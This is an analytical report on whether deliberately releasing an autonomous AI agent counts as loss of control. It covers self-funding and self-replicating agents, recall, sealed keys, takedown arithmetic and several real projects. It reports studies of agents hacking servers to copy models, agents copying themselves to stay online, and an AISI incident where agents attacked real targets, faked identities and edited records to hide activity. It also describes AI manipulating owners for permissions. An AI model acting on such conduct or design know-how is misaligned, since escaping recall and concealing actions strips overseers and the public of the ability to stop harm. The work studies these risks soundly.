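# Whether deliberate human release of autonomous AI counts as loss of control

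## The question and the terms it depends on

In discussions of AI risk, "loss of control" refers to AI systems running without anyone being able to direct or stop them. Most writing on it concerns systems that escape the control of people trying to keep it. But a person can also start such a system on purpose and give up the means of stopping it, and authorities disagree about what to call that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, counts deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic AI among the ways loss of control could occur. RAND's policy study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* ties the term to a failure of human oversight with "unintended" consequences, a description that doesn't easily fit deliberate release. Such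 a release could also be called misuse, the plainer term for doing something dangerous with a tool.

### Two agents

Two invented cases show where the difficulty lies.

In a hypothetical case this report calls the escaped agent, a small trading firm runs an AI agent on its own servers. Over one weekend the agent copies itself to rented servers in several countries, opens a cryptocurrency wallet, moves money into it and uses it to pay the rent. Nobody at the firm told it to do any of this. On Monday the firm switches off its own machines, but the copies keep trading. The firm has no password to them and does not know where they are. When a hosting company finds and deletes one copy, the others start a replacement elsewhere.

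A programmer working alone builds the same kind of agent from the same model. She gives it a wallet with money in it and tells it to trade, pay for its servers and keep copies of itself running in several countries. Then she destroys the only login keys. On Monday, neither she nor anyone else can stop it. We call this the released agent.

An investigator who examined only the running copies could not tell which agent had escaped and which had been deliberately released. Do both count as loss of control, or only the escaped one?

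The cases have some precedent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes recent incidents in which AI models broke through the boundaries set for them and acted against real systems without anyone's authorisation. Casper and Mindermann report that some agents already earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. But the cases simply assume that the copies survive every attempt to remove them. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann judged that AI capabilities still fell short of what a full loss of control would require.

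### Handing over a task and handing over the switch

Both agents are *autonomous AI systems*, which plan and act over many steps without a person approving each one. The term covers an agent that spends a month selling a collection of used books, writing the listings and haggling with buyers, but not a chatbot that answers one question and waits for the next. The model is one part of the system. The *developer* is the organisation that trained the model, and a *host* is a company or network that supplies the computing, payment or model access the system runs on. The programmer in the second case used an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so she needed nobody's permission and the developer could not withdraw her access.

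*Recall* is the practical ability of a person or organization to stop, redirect or modify a running system. A cloud company that can suspend the account on which an agent runs has recall over that agent, even if the person who started the agent has lost access to the account. A court order to shut down copies of an agent does not provide recall if nobody can find them.

*Delegation* means letting a system act alone while someone keeps the ability to recall it. A traveller delegates when she has an agent book her flights but can cut off its access to her credit card at any moment. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds that responsibility and accountability go with the authority, that both sides need clear boundaries, and that someone monitors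 the work continuously, at intervals or when some event calls for it.

Giving an agent more freedom does not by itself turn delegation into release. Tomašev and colleagues allow for agents with full autonomy to choose their own sub-goals, so long as mechanisms exist to keep their work safe. Whether the agent's actions are reversible also matters little, since the traveller can still switch her agent off after it buys a non-refundable ticket.

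*Deliberate release* is knowingly starting an autonomous AI system while giving up recall or arranging not to have it. The person or group that does this is the *releaser*. The programmer gave up recall when she destroyed the keys. She could instead have arranged never to have it, by having the software generate its own keys on a machine she could not open. Someone who loses a password by accident is not a releaser, because the act has to be knowing.

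In the AI industry, "release" also means making a model available for others to use, study or modify. A developer can't take back an open-weight model after publishing it, but publishing it doesn't start an agent. The programmer released an agent that ran on a model its developer had released in this commercial sense.

### What "loss of control" covers

The usual policy definition of loss of control comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which 96 experts wrote with advice from an international panel. In a loss-of-control scenario, one or more general-purpose AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control ...". General-purpose systems can perform a wide variety of tasks. The report defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways.

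Recall is slightly narrower than that, because it doesn't include oversight. Casper and Mindermann use "control" to mean the activity of monitoring a system and intervening where needed. Someone who has a working off switch but never looks at the agent has recall, but is not controlling the agent in their sense.

Under Bengio's definition, control is lost only when no one controls the AI system. Suppose a thief copies a company's model and runs it on his own machines, where he can shut it down. The company has lost control of that copy, but the definition isn't met because the thief controls it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) takes the developer's point of view and counts control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does. By that test alone, the stolen copy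 might well qualify. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that control is relative to who holds it and at what level, so one party can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it.

The second edition of the safety report changed the other half of the definition. In the chapter on loss of control, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe regaining control as "extremely costly or impossible", while their glossary keeps the 2025 wording. The two wordings can give different results. If governments could end an agent by shutting down every data centre of a large cloud company for a week, the path to regaining control would be clear but ruinous. That would be loss of control by the chapter's wording and arguably not by the glossary's. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had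 already pointed out that the 2025 definition left open whether a case would count if recovery was possible but very difficult and costly. Both wordings give the same result for the two invented agents, because nobody knows where all the copies are, and a search thorough enough to find them would mean inspecting hosts across the world.

Bengio also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In *active* loss of control, the system works against human control, for instance by hiding its actions or making itself hard to shut down. The escaped agent is an example. In *passive* loss of control, people stop exercising control because they delegate or trust too much. For example, a bank's loan officers might approve whatever the software recommends until nobody there can explain why the bank lends to one applicant and not to another. The bank may still be able to turn the software off, but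 nobody there would know when to do so.

The released agent is hard to place in this scheme. It may never have worked against anyone, since nobody was trying to keep control of it, and the programmer did not gradually come to rely on it too much. A further term, *intentional loss of control*, covers loss of control that a person meant to cause, by design or by instruction. The dispute is about whether this term covers the released agent.

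### Misuse and misalignment

*Misuse* occurs when a person uses an AI system to cause harm or commit a crime. For example, a hacker might use one to help attack a power grid. *Misalignment* is a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Bengio's example is an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail and hack a philosophy professor who was using it, though nobody had intended it to do so.

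Whether something counts as misuse or misalignment depends on whose intentions matter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines both by the developer's intentions. Misuse is when a user instructs the system to cause harm that the developer did not intend, and misalignment is when the system itself knowingly causes such harm. For Bengio, the reference point depends on the context and may be the developer, the operator, the user, a community or society as a whole. The released agent does what the programmer told it to do, so it could be well aligned with her and badly misaligned with everyone else. Whether she misused it would depend on what harm, if any, she meant to do.

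A single event can also involve both misalignment and misuse. Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas overlap, and describe a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own parameters.

### State, path and answerability

Much of the confusion goes away if we ask separately what state a system is in, how it got there, and who is accountable for it.

| | Escaped agent | Released agent |
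|---|---|---|
| State on Monday | Copies are running and nobody can stop, redirect or modify them | The same |
| Path to that state | The agent copied itself out, against the firm's intentions | The programmer started the agent and destroyed the only keys |
| Who might be answerable | The firm, the model's developer, the hosts | The programmer, the model's developer, the hosts |

On its face, Bengio's definition describes a state and sets no condition on how that state came about, unless the words "loss" and "come to operate" imply one. Other definitions do set such a condition. RAND's includes the word "unintended", and IST's *Q&A* (2026) requires that models diverge from authorised constraints until a human operator can no longer prevent or limit undesired outcomes. The escaped agent plainly diverged from what the firm had authorised. The released agent stayed within what the programmer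 authorised, though the developer or a host might have authorised much less.

Neither of the other two determines answerability in any simple way. The firm may have been careless even though it intended nothing. The programmer intended the state, but perhaps not what the agent then did. A host that rented out a server without checking who was paying is about equally answerable in both cases.

### What the label decides

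Some rules already use the term "loss of control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess, as Uuk and colleagues note. California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models must identify and report, according to Stix and colleagues. If deliberately releasing an agent does not count as loss of control, the release may trigger neither duty, or may trigger one written for a different danger.

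The safeguards also differ. Shah and colleagues sort risks partly by which actor has bad intent, because bad people and bad AI systems require different defences. They propose preventing misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from the wrong users, which involves training models to refuse harmful requests, restricting access and monitoring use. They propose addressing misalignment through better oversight and training of the model, with a second line of defence that treats it like an untrusted insider. A developer who classed the released agent as misuse would want to know who the programmer was and how she got the model, while one who classed it with the escaped agent would look first at how the model behaves when unmonitored.

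The label also affects what researchers study. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experiments bearing on loss of control and found the evidence for it "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious gaps. They considered only active loss of control that no human intended, so the review does not cover the agent the programmer released. But one of the eight properties they examined was autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running, and the programmer's agent needs that ability as much as the firm's does.

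## What deliberate release looks like in practice

The programmer in the invented case destroyed her only keys and left copies of the agent in several countries. In most real projects, somebody can still recall the agent, though not always the person who started it.

### Who can still stop the agent

The owner can usually take back control. People leave agents running for months, let them handle money and seldom look at them, but keep the passwords. This is delegation, however careless, and it can involve large sums. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes how Terminal of Truths, a chatbot that the AI researcher Andy Ayrey set up on the social network X, secured $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. A joke cryptocurrency tied to the bot later reached a paper value of $1 billion. But Ayrey also held the bot's password and wallet key, as Nous Research pointed out in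 *Setting your pet rock free*, and could post in its name or move its money without anyone noticing.

Suppose the programmer had destroyed her keys but left the agent on a single rented server, paying the rent from its own wallet. The hosting company, rather than the programmer, could then recall the agent by shutting down the server. The money in the wallet wouldn't protect the agent, because the agent couldn't spend it while the server was off.

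Spreading copies over several hosts takes that power away from any one company, but the owner can keep it. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) presents EternalSeedBox, a design for a fleet of file-sharing servers that pay for their own hosting. Each server holds a Bitcoin wallet, and fixed rules determine every twelve hours whether it extends its lease or pays for a new server and installs a copy of itself there. No language model does the planning, so the system is simpler than the released agent. Once the first server is running, no person has to manage the fleet. Yet every server checks a shared code store once a minute and installs whatever it finds, so whoever controls that store can change the whole fleet with one update. Dogariu and Pouwelse want to replace this with a community vote on updates, which would give the voters the power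 of recall.

A person can also set up an AI so that they never have its passwords. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed area of a processor, and a program inside it can create passwords that nobody outside can read, including the machine's owner. The AI company Nous Research and a partner team used one for TEE_HEE, a chatbot with its own X account and wallet. The builders wanted to prove that no human was writing the posts, and they could not post as the bot or alter it as long as the area stayed sealed.

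The deployers could still recall the bot in several ways. The software returned the account passwords to them after seven days, they could unplug the one machine it ran on at any time, and the outside service that supplied its language model could have refused its requests. Recall is hard when an agent has sealed keys and runs on many hosts, because the deployer can't get into any copy and no single company can switch them all off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the two fields, lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining them, but leaves open which such threats are realistic.

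An agent can also lose its owner without anyone releasing it. Owners die, forget passwords, or belong to online collectives that drift apart. Hu and Fangting (2026) call these ownerless agents "feral" in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*. A blockchain doesn't register an owner's death, so the wallet keeps paying and the agent keeps working, with nobody watching for changes in its behaviour. Even running out of money may not stop the agent for good, since a stranger could top up the wallet decades later and restart it. The paper is a work of speculative design that argues this could happen but documents no case. Its one real example of agents operating this way, the Spore.fun project, had an active team behind it.

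Abandoning an agent can count as deliberate release, although an owner's death does not. An owner who throws away the password, knowing that her agent pays for its own hosting, has done the same thing as the programmer, only later.

Publishing a model's weights, the industry's other sense of "release", is none of these things, since it starts no agent.

### Four levels and two conditions

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the fullest account of how an agent might move from its owner's control to no one's. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains the resources it needs and acts online without ongoing human participation. It describes four levels on the way to becoming one.

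- At Level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing and the money. Shutting down the process or cancelling the passwords ends the agent.
- At Level 2 the agent holds its own money and earns enough to cover its costs. It still depends on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has.
- At Level 3 the agent rents new machines, transfers its keys and memory to them, and carries on when a host deletes a copy.
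- At Level 4 it also revises its own tools, strategies and code, so that it can keep going when a platform blocks it or a source of income dries up.

Level 2 requires that expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least equal operating cost. Qu and colleagues break this cost down into model use, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that needs four tries to finish a job pays for all four but earns revenue only for the finished job.

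The condition for Level 3 is that new copies appear faster than hosts and authorities take old ones down. Suppose ten copies are running, each starts 0.5 new copies a day on average, and takedowns remove 0.3 per copy per day. The population grows at a net rate of 0.2 per copy per day, so after ten days there are about 10 × e^(0.2 × 10), or 74 copies. If takedowns rise to 0.6, the net rate is −0.1, so about 4 copies remain after ten days and the expected number is below one by day 24.

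A small population can die out by chance. With takedowns at 0.3, and if each copy's fate is independent of the others, the descendants of a single copy have a 0.3/0.5, or 60%, chance of dying out. For a population that starts with ten copies, the chance is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The assumption of independence favors survival, though. If every copy buys its model access from the same company, that company can stop them all in an afternoon.

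Neither condition depends on anyone's intentions or on who holds a key. The levels measure how much an agent depends on a particular sponsor or host, which doesn't determine whether anyone can recall it. TEE_HEE depended on its builders' machine, as a Level 1 agent would, but for a week they could not alter it. EternalSeedBox's owner can rewrite every copy of it, even though it copies itself like a Level 3 agent.

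Recall can therefore also become impossible without any new human decision. Suppose a man starts a Level 2 agent, keeps no password, and counts on the hosting company to shut it down if it causes trouble. If the agent earns a surplus and rents a second server from another company, the first company can no longer shut it down alone. Hosting companies could produce the same result by taking agents down more slowly. In the example above, a drop in the takedown rate from 0.6 to 0.3 turns a shrinking population into a growing one.

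The developer's control also depends on how the agent holds its money. Qu and colleagues describe a shared wallet, from which the developer can withdraw funds to leave the copies unable to pay their rent. They also describe independent wallets, which give the developer no control. In a third design, each copy keeps its own money and pays the developer a share of any surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the designs that pay the developer to appear first. Even a shared wallet gives only slow control, since a copy whose rent is paid through the end of the month will run until then.

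### Spore.fun

Spore.fun, the best-documented attempt to build agents of this kind, went live on 25 December 2024. Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network, which rents out sealed computing, created it as a survival contest among language-model agents. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on X and paid for its computing out of the proceeds. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If the value stayed below that for too long, such as two weeks, the agent was to delete itself. The project's rules allowed only AIs to create new AIs.

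Hu and Rong followed the posts and transactions of Phala's agents for four months and interviewed two of the core developers. They found that people intervened often, although Phala advertises agents that evolve "without human intervention". Trading bots and speculators wiped out a generation of agents by buying up the offspring's tokens the moment they went on sale. The developers rewrote the launch procedure, then rewrote it again when the new version angered ordinary buyers. They also had a kill switch that could end any agent, even though nobody could read the agents' keys.

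X capped the number of posts and could suspend accounts it judged inauthentic. Suspension would have deprived an agent of income by cutting it off from the people who bought its token, but the agent would have kept running, so this power falls short of recall.

Copying worked, producing two agents in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. These transactions involved real money and show that software can pay for its own servers for months, but not that it can cover that expense by selling something people need. The money came from speculation on the tokens, and Qu and colleagues regard dependence on that single source as a weakness of most agents of this type.

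The token market that was supposed to pay for the original agent's computing has since almost disappeared. On 27 November 2026, all the agent's tokens together were worth about $61,600, down from $1.1 million in May 2025, according to CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price*. The token's price was 99.92% below its January 2025 peak, and about seven cents' worth was traded that day. The price doesn't show whether the agent is still running, but at that value the agent could not reproduce under its own rules.

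### Automaton

Automaton, from February 2026, is open-source software for starting an AI agent that covers its own running costs. It is part of Conway, a project of the entrepreneur Sigil Wen. According to AI Explorer's *Automaton*, the agent can earn cryptocurrency, buy computing, register web addresses and copy itself. The stated aim is an AI that can "earn its own existence" without needing a human. Three built-in rules require the agent to do no harm, create value and be transparent. The project calls these rules immutable, but people who download open-source code can generally edit it before they run it.

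Wen defends the project as a safety measure. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises a 19 February interview in which Wen argued that it is better to build autonomous AI in the open than behind closed doors. Wen also predicted that agents will outnumber people as computing gets cheaper.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, publicly objected that the project lengthens the distance between AI systems and human feedback. He argued that for now this means agents produce material of little use to anyone, and that once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, it raises the risk of irreversible harm. Publishing the code doesn't resolve this objection, because it lets outsiders study how an agent works but gives them no way to stop one that is running. The objection also applies whether or not the agents make money, since an agent that relies on its creator's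 credit is just as far from human feedback.

The financial claims go well beyond the evidence. TBPN Digest reports that thousands of agents are already running, competing for revenue from prediction markets and software sales and using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. The count comes from the project's own side, and the credits are evidence of spending. Showing that an agent supports itself would require publishing both its income and its costs. In April, two months after the interview, Qu and colleagues still wrote that no fully self-sovereign agent existed and that evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods was limited. In August, Hu and Fangting used Spore.fun as their real case.

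### Copying without help

AI agents have quickly become better at copying models to other computers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) describes tests in which agents were told to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, which is nine months older. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%, compared with zero for GPT-5, though GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs.

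Neither company's model copied itself, because its weights sit on the developer's own servers. The agents installed Qwen, an open-weight model from China, instead. But a fairly small version of Qwen copied itself in 33% of its runs. In a longer test, after a single instruction, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next machine. The researchers then ended the experiment. Some agents in the study downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the previous machine, so published weights can also help an agent that is already running.

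This is close to what the programmer's agent would need, since she too would be giving an instruction. However, the test was easy in important ways. Each server had a single simple weakness and no defences, and nobody was trying to find and delete the copies. In the terms of Qu and colleagues, the experiment gives evidence about the rate of new copies but not about the rate of takedown. The agents also got round the condition about money by stealing their computing, which left them no rent to pay, but theft gives the owners of the machines a strong reason to hunt the copies down.

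Clark reports in his newsletter that in another experiment, an agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited 53% of those, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where the exploit worked, using ready-made tools for the copying. It therefore completed all three steps about 37% of the time. Although each step was fairly reliable, the full sequence failed more often than it succeeded, and an agent that has to survive for months must complete many more steps.

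Some agents copy themselves without being asked to. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) told agents to keep a service available in a test cluster while an automatic process kept shutting parts of it down. To succeed, an agent had to set up a separate copy that the process did not touch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of its runs and DeepSeek-V3 in half, while 14 of the 21 model configurations never did. The copies stayed inside the cluster, where the operators could delete them, but a person who only means to delegate could still get an agent that copies itself by telling it to stay online.

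Reviews lag behind results like these. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" in October 2026 because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results, but they covered only systems available up to mid-2025. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026, before the May experiments, so it is out of date on this point. And the newest model that Air and colleagues tested dates from March, so their success rates probably understate what models can do as of December.

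### Earning without help

There is much less evidence that agents can pay for themselves. Qu and colleagues cite a test on real freelance projects in which a leading agent completed 2.5% to an acceptable standard, though that was in 2025 and newer agents should do better. They also mention a builder who reported that his agent wrote over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. One cheap model costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous use, so at that price the builder would have made a small profit. But this is one person's account of one week, and a website that pays for machine-written posts may change its rules.

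Failures are easy to find. Build or Die, a platform where agents work with a limited budget, lists the agents that have used theirs up. One agent that ran out of money in May 2026 had gone through 950 cycles of activity without attracting a customer. Another had served five requests, all free.

Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulations of EternalSeedBox show more clearly how much the money matters, because they ran the same code with and without income. The fleet without income started with €10,000 and grew to 33 servers within 25 days. It then had no money left to grow, and its last server expired on day 153. The fleet with income kept roughly 40 to 80 servers running for 510 simulated days, replacing the ones that died. The simulator paid that fleet ten times each server's rent, partly because about half the payments were lost. Dogariu and Pouwelse did not test where such income would come from,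 and they regard that as the main problem to solve before the fleet could run for real.

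## Whether control that is given away is control lost

Both sides accept that nobody can stop the programmer's agent. They disagree about whether this counts as *loss* of control, because the only person who held the keys got rid of them on purpose.

### Two short arguments

The argument that deliberate release is loss of control has three premises:

1. Loss of control is a state, in which an AI system is running and nobody can direct or stop it.
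2. People can bring about a state on purpose as well as by accident.
3. Releasing an agent without any means of recall brings about that state.

If all three are true, deliberate release is one of the ways in which loss of control happens. The argument against this has only two premises:

1. To lose something is to be deprived of it against one's will.
2. The programmer gave up control of her agent willingly.

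On this view she did not lose control, so her release was not a loss of control.

The claim about purpose and accident is the safest of the five. A ship is on the seabed whether its crew scuttled it or it hit a reef. How it got there can still matter for other purposes, since an owner who told his insurer that a scuttled ship was lost at sea would be misleading the insurer.

Releasing an autonomous AI leads to loss of control only if nobody can stop the system afterwards. An agent running on a single rented server does not meet this condition, because the hosting company can switch it off.

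Bengio evidently considers loss of control a state, because the 2025 safety report describes an intentional kind. According to the report, a single motivated person with a capable enough system may be able to "cede control to it" by telling it to resist interference and ignore later requests. The programmer did not explicitly tell her agent to resist, but she did tell it to keep copies running. It will therefore replace any copy that a host deletes, which has much the same effect as resisting.

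Other industries' use of "loss of control" doesn't settle whether deliberate release counts. Stix and colleagues found that the phrase's meaning varies even within one industry. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, which depends on what someone intended. It can also mean that a remote pilot can't command a drone, whatever anyone intended.

An agent that nobody ever controlled, such as one that generates its own sealed keys, is a harder problem for the state view. Chin and colleagues mention a general argument that people can't lose control of AI because they never had it. Yet whoever launches such an agent controls whether it starts and what its first instructions are, and that control ends at launch. Bengio's wording, that systems "come to operate" outside anyone's control, also fits an agent that nobody could control from the moment it started.

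In ordinary English, a person can lose something willingly. People lose weight on purpose, and an American who renounces her citizenship receives a certificate of loss of nationality. But a woman who hands her purse to a stranger hasn't lost it. Since giving something up only sometimes counts as losing it, the word "loss" alone can't settle whether control that is given away is lost.

### Whose control

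The argument against has a bigger gap. Its conclusion that no control was lost rests on the programmer's willingness, which shows only that *she* was not deprived of anything. Other people had some control over her agent too.

Before she destroyed the keys, a court could have ordered her to switch the agent off, or the police could have seized her laptop and done it themselves. Neither had keys of its own, so when she destroyed hers, they also lost the ability to stop the agent. Suppose one tenant in a block of flats fills the building's only water shut-off valve with cement. Even if she is happy with the result, her neighbours never agreed to it, and they can't turn off the water when a pipe bursts.

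Other people could have had the programmer's agent stopped on Friday and can't on Monday. That is true even if the neighbours had a right to the valve and the public had no claim on the agent while it was doing no harm. This difference in rights bears on whether the programmer wronged anyone.

The same point applies if loss of control is a harm in itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reports a view that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm whatever happens next. A person who wanted to lose control presumably doesn't suffer that harm, but other people might.

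Consent could settle the question only if everyone gave it, and a lone programmer's consent falls far short of that. Bengio quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who has argued that AI could displace humanity and that "we should not resist succession". If every living person took that view and they handed over control together, the argument that willingly giving up control is not losing it would have real force, although children born later would have had no say.

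The model's developer is in a different position, because the model was open-weight and the developer could not steer it once the programmer had downloaded it. If control means that the developer can steer the system, as in the test of Uuk and colleagues, it was gone before the programmer released anything, and would have been gone even if she had kept her keys and used the model to sort her email. The test suits a company overseeing its own models, but it can't distinguish delegation from release when the model is open-weight.

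### Setting goals and holding a switch

A more serious objection to counting the released agent as a loss of control is that someone may still control it. It is doing what the programmer told it to do. If that means she controls it, Bengio's definition doesn't apply.

Chin and colleagues' account of control implies that this is at least partly right. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. A person needs some means of reaching her goals but needn't direct each step. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling any one sheep. Control is also relative to a goal, so someone can have control over one goal but not another.

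By this standard the programmer is in control of at least one goal. She wanted an agent that would go on trading, and she set up one that reliably does. She may even have more control over that goal than before, because nobody can now force her to abandon it. Bengio lists protecting a system from outside interference among the motives for ceding control. Chin and colleagues also allow that people sometimes have to give up control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one, as when a manager lets experts solve a difficult problem in their own way.

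But for Chin and colleagues, control requires more than getting what one asked for. A person must also be able to change her goals as circumstances change. They describe a tourist who runs into severe traffic on the way to the airport, refuses to change his route, misses the flight and loses the whole holiday. The programmer has made herself permanently unable to change course. If she later decides that the agent is cheating people, or just wants her money back, it will go on trading. In Chin and colleagues' terms, she would keep control over a goal she no longer wanted and lose control over the higher goals it was supposed to serve.

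The answer is simpler on Bengio's account, which treats control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it. The programmer may be able to watch the trades, since many blockchains are public, but she cannot adjust or halt the agent. She therefore lost control once she no longer had the keys, even if the agent does what she wants.

On both accounts, the programmer has no control once she changes her mind. While she is still happy with the agent, Chin and colleagues would credit her with control over one goal, and Bengio would not. Bengio's account is better for classifying releases, because people want control over an AI system mainly for when it goes wrong, and the programmer passes Chin and colleagues' test only while she is happy with the agent.

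However, an owner who has no keys may still be able to recall an obedient agent. If the programmer's agent reads its email and does whatever she asks, she can stop it by writing to it. Uuk and colleagues make the general point that a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable. This is presumably why Bengio's example contains two instructions, one to resist interference and one to ignore later requests. Without the second, the person who gave the first could take it back. To release an agent completely, the programmer has to tell it to disregard her or leave herself no way to reach it.

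### Mistakes, refusals and pressure

A man starts a self-copying agent and keeps a stop command, which every copy is supposed to check for once an hour. Some weeks later the agent rewrites part of its own code, and the copies no longer check. He hasn't deliberately released the agent, because he believes he can stop it whenever he likes, but the command hasn't worked since the rewrite.

If loss has to be involuntary, this man has lost control and the programmer has not, although nobody can stop either agent. That is an odd result for anyone who has to deal with the agents, because it would make the classification of a running system depend on what its owner believed. The man may also find out later than everyone else. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) points out that loss of control is fully observable only once a system can no longer be reliably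 contained or shut down. He could have found out sooner by trying to stop one copy every week as a drill.

Suppose a man's agent is defrauding pensioners and the police ask him to shut it down. His stop command works, but he refuses to use it. This is not loss of control in Bengio's sense, because one person still has control. The pensioners are no better off, but the authorities have options that they lack in the programmer's case, since they can arrest him, search his house for the password or offer him a deal. If he dies without telling anyone the password, and no host can stop the agent either, it becomes a loss of control even though the agent itself has not changed.

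Some agents could be stopped only by a government, and only at enormous cost. Stix and colleagues account for such cases by dividing loss of control into three degrees. *Deviation* covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control covers events that do great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction. The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.

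This scheme is useful for disasters but does not obviously cover the released agent. Stix and colleagues measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt with the same estimate of economic damage. An agent that nobody can stop but that does little harm would therefore score low on both. Such cases are quite possible. Bengio notes that computer viruses have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet.

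Whether anyone can recall an agent in practice also depends partly on how much harm it is doing, because stopping it may cause serious disruption. No government would shut down a large cloud company to end an agent that steals $1 million a month, but one might if the agent were disabling hospitals. An agent could therefore be beyond recall in practice because it does too little harm to justify the disruption of stopping it.

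Suppose instead that the programmer destroys her keys but sets every copy to delete itself after thirty days. Nobody can recall the copies during that time, but there is a clear path back, which is to wait. *A Behavioural Framework* handles this case well because its definition of loss of control requires a system to be outside effective human *or automated* control, and the timer is a form of automated control. However, the timer has to work, and an agent that can rewrite its own code may remove it.

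Pressure is a problem for the argument from willingness. If a criminal gang threatens a man's family until he releases an agent and destroys the keys, he gives up control against his will, much as a robbery victim hands over a wallet. Most pressure is milder. A start-up's investors might insist on an agent with no off switch because customers will pay more for one, and the founder might agree reluctantly. Anyone who thinks loss must be involuntary has to say how much reluctance makes a release involuntary.

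The pressure might even come from the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that as people form stronger emotional attachments to AI systems, some may seek to remove restrictions on ethical grounds. It also stresses that it is uncertain whether many people have such motives. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate users into granting them more permissions. If an agent talked its owner into destroying the keys, her deliberate choice would also be how the agent escaped, so the case would be both a release and an escape.

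The last difficult case is an agent that stops doing what its releaser wanted. For six months the programmer's agent trades as instructed. Then it revises its strategy to increase its income and starts selling stolen passwords. Chin and colleagues call this kind of gradual change goal drift. On their account, the programmer still controlled one goal until then, and now she loses control of that too. On Bengio's account, she lost control six months earlier, and the password sales are a consequence. Bengio's account is more useful to anyone trying to prevent the harm, because the time to act was before she destroyed the keys.

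She knew that she would be unable to correct the agent, so she accepted the risk of something like the password sales, but she didn't choose them. The argument from willingness therefore gives an unstable answer, because the agent may at any point do something she didn't choose, even though she voluntarily gave up the ability to recall it.

### Open internet access at the AI Security Institute

People also give agents a great deal of freedom while keeping the ability to recall them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes one of its own cases from July 2026 in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI ran 122 trials in which agents, using seven models, attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against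 hacking.

In ten of the runs, agents went on to take 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to vouch for the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

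On a quick reading, this looks a little like deliberate release. AISI connected the agents to the internet on purpose, and the legal news service Out-Law reports that they had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing" there. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the technical report's statement that the access was "not due to sandbox escape" and finds the attacks entirely unsurprising given that set-up.

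But AISI could recall the AI the whole time. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines, which the programmer couldn't have done even in a year.

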